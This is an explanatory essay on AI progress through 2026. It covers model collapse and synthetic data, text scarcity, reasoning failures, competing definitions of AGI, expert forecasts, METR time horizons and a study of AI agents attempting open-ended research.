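A bell curve is the simplest case. Suppose a program draws 100 numbers from a bell curve, fits a new curve to them, draws 100 numbers from the new curve, and so on. It measures the spread of each sample around that sample's own average, which lies slightly closer to the numbers than the true average does. The estimated variance is therefore 1% too small on average, and after t generations the expected variance is

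(1 − 1/100)^t × the original variance

After 100 generations, 37% of the original variance is left. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance corrects this bias, so the average over many runs stays level. But a few runs with large increases hold up that average, and in a typical run the variance still falls to about 36% of the original.

With a million numbers in each sample, the expected loss over 100 generations is only about 0.01%. Rare items disappear much sooner. If an expression occurs in one sentence in a million, a random sample of a million sentences has a 37% chance of omitting it, and a model trained only on a sample without it has no example to learn from. Model collapse would therefore affect unusual facts and expressions first, and models already recall rare facts poorly.

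Both examples discard the old data in each generation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, studied what happens when developers add synthetic data to the real data instead. For linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions, they could calculate the answer. If each generation replaces the data, the error after 100 generations is 100 times the error after the first. If the data accumulate, the error from generation i is only about 1/i² as large as the first, and the total can't exceed

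1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the first error. The researchers found the same difference in small language models trained on children's stories, which got worse when synthetic stories replaced the originals but not when they were added to them.

The web is closer to the case where synthetic text is added to human text instead of replacing it, because old pages and old crawls remain available. But the training sets in Gerstgrasser et al. grew with every generation. A developer that can train on only a fixed number of tokens would have to use less human text as the synthetic share rose, unless it gave human text more weight. Doing so is easy for pages from before 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and much harder for newer ones.

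### Machine-written text on the web

OpenAI's models produced about 100 billion words a day in early 2024. Villalobos and colleagues note that this is 36.5 trillion words a year, close to their estimate of all the high-quality words in Common Crawl. Most of these words were presumably answers to individual users and never appeared on a public page, so the figure indicates how much text models can produce rather than their share of the web.

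In October 2025 Graphite, a search marketing company, reported a more direct measurement. It ran a detection program on 65,000 English articles from Common Crawl and classified about half of the recently published ones as mostly machine-written. The share had risen quickly after ChatGPT's release but had been roughly level since the spring of 2024. Detectors make mistakes, and the study covered only articles, not forum discussions or other pages. The estimate of about half applies to new articles, which are only a small part of the web.

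Machine-written text would do less harm if it were as varied as human writing. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (Tripto, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared comments from 35 models with human comments on the same YouTube videos. A single model tended to repeat itself and miss some subjects that people raised. Under a trailer for the game PUBG, for instance, people quoted the game's catchphrase "winner winner chicken dinner". Combining several models and giving each a different aspect to comment on made the results more like the human comments, but still less varied. The study used human comments from 2018 and 2019 partly to avoid contamination by AI, which is harder to rule out in comments from 2026.

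There is little public evidence that machine-written text accidentally included in training data has made any leading model worse. The experiments in which models collapsed excluded most or all human text from training, which no sensible developer would do. The more likely harm is gradual, as new crawls contain less material that is not already in earlier ones.

### Synthetic data and checkable tasks

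Developers have been deliberately training models on machine-written text. In mathematics, a model can write many problems and solutions, and a program can keep only the solutions that pass a check. The check adds information about which answers are right, so the result is more than a sample of what the model would have written anyway. The bell-curve program adds no such information, so its errors build up.

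This kind of training can generate a large amount of text from a small amount of human material. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training started from tens of millions of tokens of human-provided problems and generated trillions of tokens of attempts, on the order of 100,000 times as many.

Such training still works less well where only another model can judge the answers, and it requires a model that sometimes succeeds. Smaller companies can use the output of stronger models as synthetic training data. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax trained on its models' output without permission, according to Transformer.

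Developers also pay for human work that web crawlers cannot collect. Specialists write difficult problems, and companies build virtual environments in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. This work is limited by the supply of experts rather than the supply of text. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds such environments, told Transformer that finding enough experts was a serious constraint. For exercises in resisting malicious instructions, he needs people skilled at attacking AI systems, and few are good enough.

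Epoch AI suggests that images and video could increase the public stock tenfold or more, but this depends on how one converts them into tokens. Villalobos and colleagues counted each image, and each second of video, as about 30 tokens. This gave 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video, which they thought would not be enough to prevent a shortage. It is also unclear how much a model learns about law or history from video.

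If text runs out, developers can still make models larger. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that, with the stock fixed at 300 trillion tokens, larger models could deliver gains equivalent to about another hundredfold increase in computing power before progress levelled off.

### Whether a shortage has slowed progress

The closest thing to evidence of a slowdown is the disappointment over OpenAI's Orion in 2024, which two unnamed sources blamed partly on a lack of code to train on. Sutskever remarked around the same time that there is only one internet. But over the next two years, models improved greatly at mathematics, planning and unfamiliar puzzles, largely through training that needed little new human text. Any shortage of text in those years did not stop progress in fields where a program can check the answers.

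A shortage of text should show more clearly in abilities that depend on reading it, such as recalling rare facts or writing in less common languages. Factual recall improved only modestly between 2024 and 2025, but the gap between English and Yoruba on translated exam questions narrowed considerably. Neither result isolates the effect of training text, since developers changed their methods and models at the same time.

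Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought argues that the remaining limit is temporary. Since people learn from far less data, he thinks a more efficient way to learn must be possible, and he expects AI systems to help find it. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, told Transformer that much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet, because skilled workers have never written down what they know. Even if every employee of a chip factory wore a camera and described their work aloud, he thinks developers would need months of recordings, then more time to learn how to use them.

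## What the failures show about near-term general intelligence

In 2024 people often turned a list of failures into a forecast. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. Language models fail at some task, X.
2. General intelligence requires X.
3. Models will keep failing at X for a long time.
4. Therefore, general intelligence is not near.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Testing can establish that models fail at X, but whether general intelligence requires X depends on how one defines general intelligence. Some well-known failures involve skills that are poor candidates for a requirement. For example, models miscount the letters in words, but they usually receive text as tokens rather than individual letters, and few people would judge a person's intelligence by how well they count letters they can't see.

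The case against near-term general intelligence depends mostly on the claim that these failures will last, which no test result can establish on its own. The standard models of September 2024 solved almost none of the planning problems with disguised names, yet by 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro did nearly as well on such problems as a conventional planner. Predicting how long a failure will last requires knowing its cause. A failure that comes from next-token prediction should last until developers change the method, and one that comes from gaps in web text should last until they find another source.

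Listing several failures can strengthen a critic's argument against near-term general intelligence. As an invented example, suppose general intelligence requires five abilities that models lack, and models have an 80% chance of gaining each one within five years. If the chances are independent, the probability that models gain all five in that time is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. But if the five failures share a cause, one improvement could remove them all, and the probability stays near 80%.

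The argument also tends to merge three questions: whether the failures of 2024 lasted, whether language models will be enough for AGI on their own, and whether AGI is near. Leading models have largely overcome the failures in planning and unfamiliar puzzles, though they still state falsehoods. That doesn't show that language models will be enough, since much of the improvement came from training on checked answers. And AGI could be near even if language models lack something essential, provided someone soon learns how to add it.

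### Sotala's version

Kaj Sotala (2025), in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, makes the argument more carefully than most. He grants that developers could easily train a model to pass any of his tests, but he is troubled that models had not learned to do such simple things from all their other training. He sees the individual failures as symptoms of a limited ability to cope with novelty.

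His main example is a sliding puzzle with six pieces and three empty squares on a three-by-three grid. The solver has to rearrange the pieces in as few moves as possible, moving one piece at a time into a neighbouring empty square. Counting only the squares each piece must cross, and ignoring the others in its way, gives a lower limit:

2 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 15 moves

The shortest solution takes 15 moves. In Claude 3.7 Sonnet's diagrams, pieces vanished and reappeared. DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 each moved a piece diagonally at least once. GPT-4.5's response gave the minimum as 30 moves and described its solution as "carefully reasoned and optimized".

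Claude could evidently use a better method but had not recognised that it applied. When Sotala first asked how to solve such puzzles in general and only then gave it this one, it wrote a program and found the 15 moves.

Sotala also found failures in everyday use. Several models kept asking him more than one question at a time after he had told them not to. In a story, a character left her jacket in a closet with an item inside, then later touched the item in her pocket. Sotala suspects that a model retrieves a standard pattern and applies it without checking whether it fits, much as Chollet and Kambhampati had argued. His objection to Claude having two federal agents pose as health inspectors is less convincing. He thought they could have used their own authority, but a reader pointed out that real agencies sometimes pose as others.

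Readers soon tested the sliding puzzle on other models and reported that o1 and o3 solved it by writing a program that tries every position reachable in one move, then in two, and so on until it reaches the target. This search is quick because there are only 60,480 possible arrangements. OpenAI's o4-mini also found the answer. These models used a standard method, but without the hint that Claude had needed.

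Sotala's claim that later successes on his examples would provide no evidence that models were approaching AGI is too strict. If failing a puzzle is evidence that a model can't generalize, passing it must be some evidence that it can, unless the developer trained the model on that puzzle. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, months before the essay, so targeted training is unlikely to explain its success. Success on the same puzzle today would be much weaker evidence, because developers could have trained their models on the published essay.

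The newer models were not better at everything. In single games of chess against one reader, o4-mini allowed checkmate within six moves and o3 after 16, whereas the older GPT-4o played 24 reasonable moves before losing track of the board. People also fail to apply what they know, as when another reader attempted the sliding puzzle using only text and made several mistakes before solving it.

Sotala had been about 70% confident that reasoning models would not change the overall picture. During the discussion, he realised that a model could learn general habits, such as looking at a question from the opposite side or checking whether anything it had written contradicted an earlier passage. He lowered his confidence to at most 30%, but still expected AGI to need at least a few breakthroughs.

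He forecast that models would do increasingly well where a program can generate and check problems, but would produce few new results and generalize poorly elsewhere. The part about new results already looks wrong for mathematics. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), in which a forecaster scores her own predictions from January, reports that AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions within a couple of months, with proofs or counterexamples that passed formal checking. But answers are easiest to check in mathematics, so this success fits the rest of his forecast.

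### What counts as general intelligence

Whether a remaining failure matters depends on the definition of AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers one of the most detailed, defining AGI as AI with at least the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult. It divides these abilities into ten areas worth 10 points each, taken from a leading theory of human mental abilities. The tests resemble those psychologists give to people.

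| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total rose by 30 points in about two and a half years. Ten of those points came from vision and hearing, which the tested version of GPT-4 lacked. The areas also differ in difficulty, so the remaining 43 points could take much longer than the last 30, or less time. The total therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI.

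Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the ten areas equally is also a choice. They warn that a system with 90 points but none for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia. If the ten scores were multiplied instead of added, the other areas could not offset a complete failure in one, and both models would score zero.

In October 2025 the researchers thought a score of 100 was unlikely within a year. In August 2026 their website listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the total score for current models is unknown. Scores in several areas have certainly changed since then, including reasoning about new problems, for which the researchers count the ARC puzzles as one test.

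Other definitions set very different standards. Elon Musk suggested "smarter than the smartest human" in an interview that BusinessLIVE (2024) reported. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered using the ability to generate $100 billion in profit as the standard. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a narrow product, such as the iPhone, can also make a great deal of money. They use a separate term, Replacement AI, for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

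Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* collects several more definitions of general intelligence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, required that it be able to invent its own scientific hypotheses, as Einstein did with relativity. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, meant AI that could replace people in most jobs for less than a person costs, with jobs weighted by the power they carry.

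If general intelligence means passing the kinds of written tests that educated adults pass, the leading models of 2026 are close in most subjects. If it means being able to do a job, a weakness that lowers a test score by only a few points may disqualify a model, because an employee who can't remember last week's instructions is of limited use, however well they write. Under Hassabis's definition, a model could beat nearly everyone at mathematics and still fall short.

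This also makes forecasts hard to compare. In 2025 Sam Altman said AGI would probably arrive during the current American president's term, which ends in January 2029. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, thought AI that could do any intellectual task a human can was still at least decades away. They may disagree about the speed of progress, but they could also give these answers while expecting the same systems in 2029.

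### Forecasts and a bet

Musk's forecast was among the boldest of 2024. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, reported that Musk expected language models to surpass human intelligence by the end of 2025. BusinessLIVE reported that he allowed up to two years for AI smarter than the smartest human, a period that ended in April 2026. Taylor rates the prediction for 2025 as mostly false, but notes that models' uneven abilities make it hard to judge. It still looks false with the extra months, given how poorly the leading models handled open-ended research that summer. In 2025, Musk moved the date to the end of 2026 at the latest, this time for AI smarter than any human at anything.

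Altman gave a vaguer forecast in September 2024, writing that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days" but might take longer, according to Fox Business' *Open AI CEO says AI 'superintelligence' is coming sooner than you think*. Two thousand days from then is March 2030 and five thousand is June 2038, so nothing that has happened so far could show him to be wrong.

Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Taylor judges this false in any sense that matters, since the number of lines is a poor measure of programming work. Amodei's company, Anthropic, also expected AI that could match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. That deadline has not quite passed. Hassabis's estimate in 2025 was three to five years.

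Most of the predictions about 2025 that Taylor graded overestimated progress. She points out that this is partly a selection effect, because people who expect dramatic changes soon are more likely to make memorable short-term predictions. Her own prediction was too pessimistic, because she expected models to keep failing at a kind of word puzzle that is easy for people, but reasoning models succeeded.

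Marcus put his doubts into a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set out ten tasks in December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, in the opinion of judges whom both men accept. The tasks are:

- follow a new film and explain its plot and characters
- do the same with a new novel
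- write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
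- turn published mathematical proofs into a form that software can check

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Ignoring everything but these sums, the bet is worth taking for Brundage only if his probability of winning, p, satisfies

p × 2,000 > (1 − p) × 20,000

which means that p must be above about 91%. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him 17%. The odds say little about Marcus's own beliefs, since he should accept them if he thinks Brundage has anything less than a 91% chance. Both men have also promised to donate their sums whatever happens, so the result decides only who chooses the charities.

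Even if AI manages everything else on the list, Brundage can win only if it also produces a prizeworthy book, screenplay or discovery, which hardly any person could do. Marcus could therefore win when AI already does most office work better than people.

Marcus predicted in 2025 that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year, and Taylor thinks he was right. She thought AI could perhaps manage the reading task. Models have since become much better at learning new games, as their scores on ARC-AGI-3 show, and many of their mathematical results come with proofs that software can check. Legal briefs remain a problem as long as models invent cases.

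### How long a task a model can finish

METR, whose tests Aschenbrenner cited in 2024, measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model can complete. Researchers time skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then have the model attempt the same ones. They fit a curve to the results, which one can write as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, the chance is exactly 50%, so h is called the 50% time horizon. The model itself may take far more or less time than the person.

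METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives GPT-4 a time horizon of 3.5 minutes. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, could complete about half of the tasks that take a software engineer around five hours. By May 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

A worker who fails half the time is not much use, so METR also reports an 80% horizon. If b is 1 and the 50% horizon is five hours (the value of b is invented), the curve gives these lengths:

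| Required chance of success | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 hours |
| 80% | 75 minutes |
| 90% | 33 minutes |
| 99% | 3 minutes |

This is why a model with a horizon of several hours may still need constant supervision. But if h doubles and b stays the same, every length in the table also doubles, so steady growth in the 50% horizon also makes models more reliable on short tasks.

The measure has other limits. The tasks have clear goals and mostly automatic scoring, which suits models trained on answers that can be checked. A five-hour software task also differs from five hours of negotiating with suppliers. METR has too few very long tasks to measure the newest models well, so it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable. The horizon is good evidence of rapid progress in software, but it doesn't show when a model could do most intellectual work.

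The speed surprised people who follow such measurements closely. In mid-January, a METR researcher forecast how far the horizon would grow during 2026. Within weeks she found the forecast much too conservative, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. By August she had scored ten other predictions in *Hurtling through 2026* and found that, overall, AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected.

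The individual results were uneven. Several systems got full marks at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, including on the kind of problem that no model had solved the year before. Claude finished two Pokémon games without special training for them. But she had found no case of an AI organising a typical 100-guest wedding by itself, including the venue, caterers and seating plan, and was unsure whether one could manage a child's birthday party. She notes that she chose milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI. She also had two AI models help with the scoring.

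Opinion moved with the results. Wiblin recalls in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that many experts had longer timelines in late 2025 than a year earlier, and that the mood reversed within months. The programmer Andrej Karpathy, for instance, called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 but was praising them as "alien tools" by December. Expert expectations that change this quickly are weak evidence about events ten years away.

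### Research without an answer key

Many forecasts of rapid AI progress, including Aschenbrenner's, depend on AI taking over AI research, which might speed up progress enormously. Models already do well at parts of this research that a program can score, such as making a small language model train faster. It is harder to test whether they can decide what to investigate and recognise when an approach has failed.

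Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a way to do so. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS but not yet public, so that a model could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data differ from the data that a model for tables relies on. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days for each question, along with $3,000 for its own use of the model, specialised chips for experiments and access to the web. The papers' original authors then graded what the agent wrote.

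The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They found the experiments poorly chosen and the writing nearly impossible to understand. In the paper on detecting changed data, the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, one of the original researchers, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

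The agents did much better at the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed most of the technical problems they encountered, although the researchers had to fix one bug in the software that ran them. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The reviewers also thought the agents' first ideas resembled their own.

The problems came afterwards. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their more ambitious ideas after small, inconclusive experiments. AI reviewers found many of the faults in their drafts that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

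Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and Narayanan, who worked on the study, were already known for doubting that AGI was close. But the scores were so low that bias is unlikely to explain them entirely, and the researchers published the reviews along with much of the other material. When they repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, the agent failed in nearly all the same ways.

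A fairer objection is that the human researchers had months, while the agents had six days. That might have been too short, although the agents did not use all the time and money they had. Leading conferences also reject most papers that people write, and research is so hard to judge that two NeurIPS committees disagreed on about a quarter of the same submissions. The study shows that these agents could not do this kind of project alone, but not how much faster a human researcher could work with their help. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had saved its staff several weeks in training a smaller model.

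If the agents lacked judgment because nobody can check research automatically, that failure could outlast most others. Developers might be able to fix it by rewarding models for satisfying the AI reviewers. But the strictest reviewer rejected every draft of the agents' final papers that it saw, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether these reviewers recognise good research or reject everything.

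### Learning from experience

A new employee often improves over months, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it begins each task with the same abilities. Anything it learns during a task has to fit into its input or into notes that other software keeps for it. This is why Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for storing long-term memories. They regard this inability as perhaps the most important obstacle to AGI.

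Long inputs can partly make up for this. A programmer can give a model an entire codebase, and an agent can summarise its work as it goes. Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with software that preserved its earlier reasoning, so such help can make a large difference within one game. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that this approach will work for jobs that require weeks of accumulated experience, because long inputs are expensive and models use them less reliably than short ones.

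Games provide evidence on both sides. One person Sotala quotes repeatedly beat o1 at tic-tac-toe with the same strategy, although the earlier games were still in the conversation. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, which *Hurtling through 2026* compares with the time a ten-year-old would need. But Pokémon is an old and much-discussed game, so the model probably knew a lot about it beforehand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which models attempt a complex board game repeatedly and have to learn from their mistakes. The results suggested that they still struggle to do so.

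Several of Sotala's readers thought memory was the main thing missing and that developers could add it without a breakthrough, for example by storing summaries of past work or regularly training the model on its own experience. ChatGPT already had a simple version in April 2025. One reader had turned such a feature off, fearing that a mistake in one conversation would carry over into the next. Continuous learning also requires choosing what is worth learning, which again takes judgment that is hard to check.

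### Whether language models will be enough

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), about three quarters of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. The question covered every current approach, and only the effect of making them larger, although people often cite the result as a verdict on language models. Someone who expects AGI in five years from language models with better memory and new kinds of training could agree with the majority, as could Aschenbrenner, who never expected scale to be enough.

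By late 2026 the leading systems were no longer language models in the sense critics meant in 2024. Developers had trained them extensively on checked answers and connected them to search engines, programming tools and stores of notes. If these count as additions to a language model, then language models alone were not enough to get even this far, but if they count as part of one, it is hard to say what evidence could show that language models are insufficient.

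LeCun's position avoids this difficulty because he names the missing part as a world model. In his 2026 conversation with Manyika, he still maintained that a system needs one to plan in new situations. The success of reasoning models at disguised planning problems counts against the stronger forms of this claim, since they plan well in at least some small worlds with exact rules. That success is much weaker evidence about planning a wedding or a research project, where nobody has written down the rules.

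Marcus has also taken a testable position. He signed *A Definition of AGI*, which gives GPT-5 full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and he has a bet that ends in 2027. His broader complaint about unreliability still applies wherever a model has to be right nearly every time.

AGI could still arrive soon even if it requires a new idea. In November 2025, Sutskever, who thinks models generalize much worse than people, expected AI that learns as well as a human within five to twenty years. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who expects a different method to replace language models, usually says "probably 5 to 25 years" and adds that nobody knows. Both ranges begin around 2030, and some of the most enthusiastic supporters of language models expect to reach AGI without a new method by about then.
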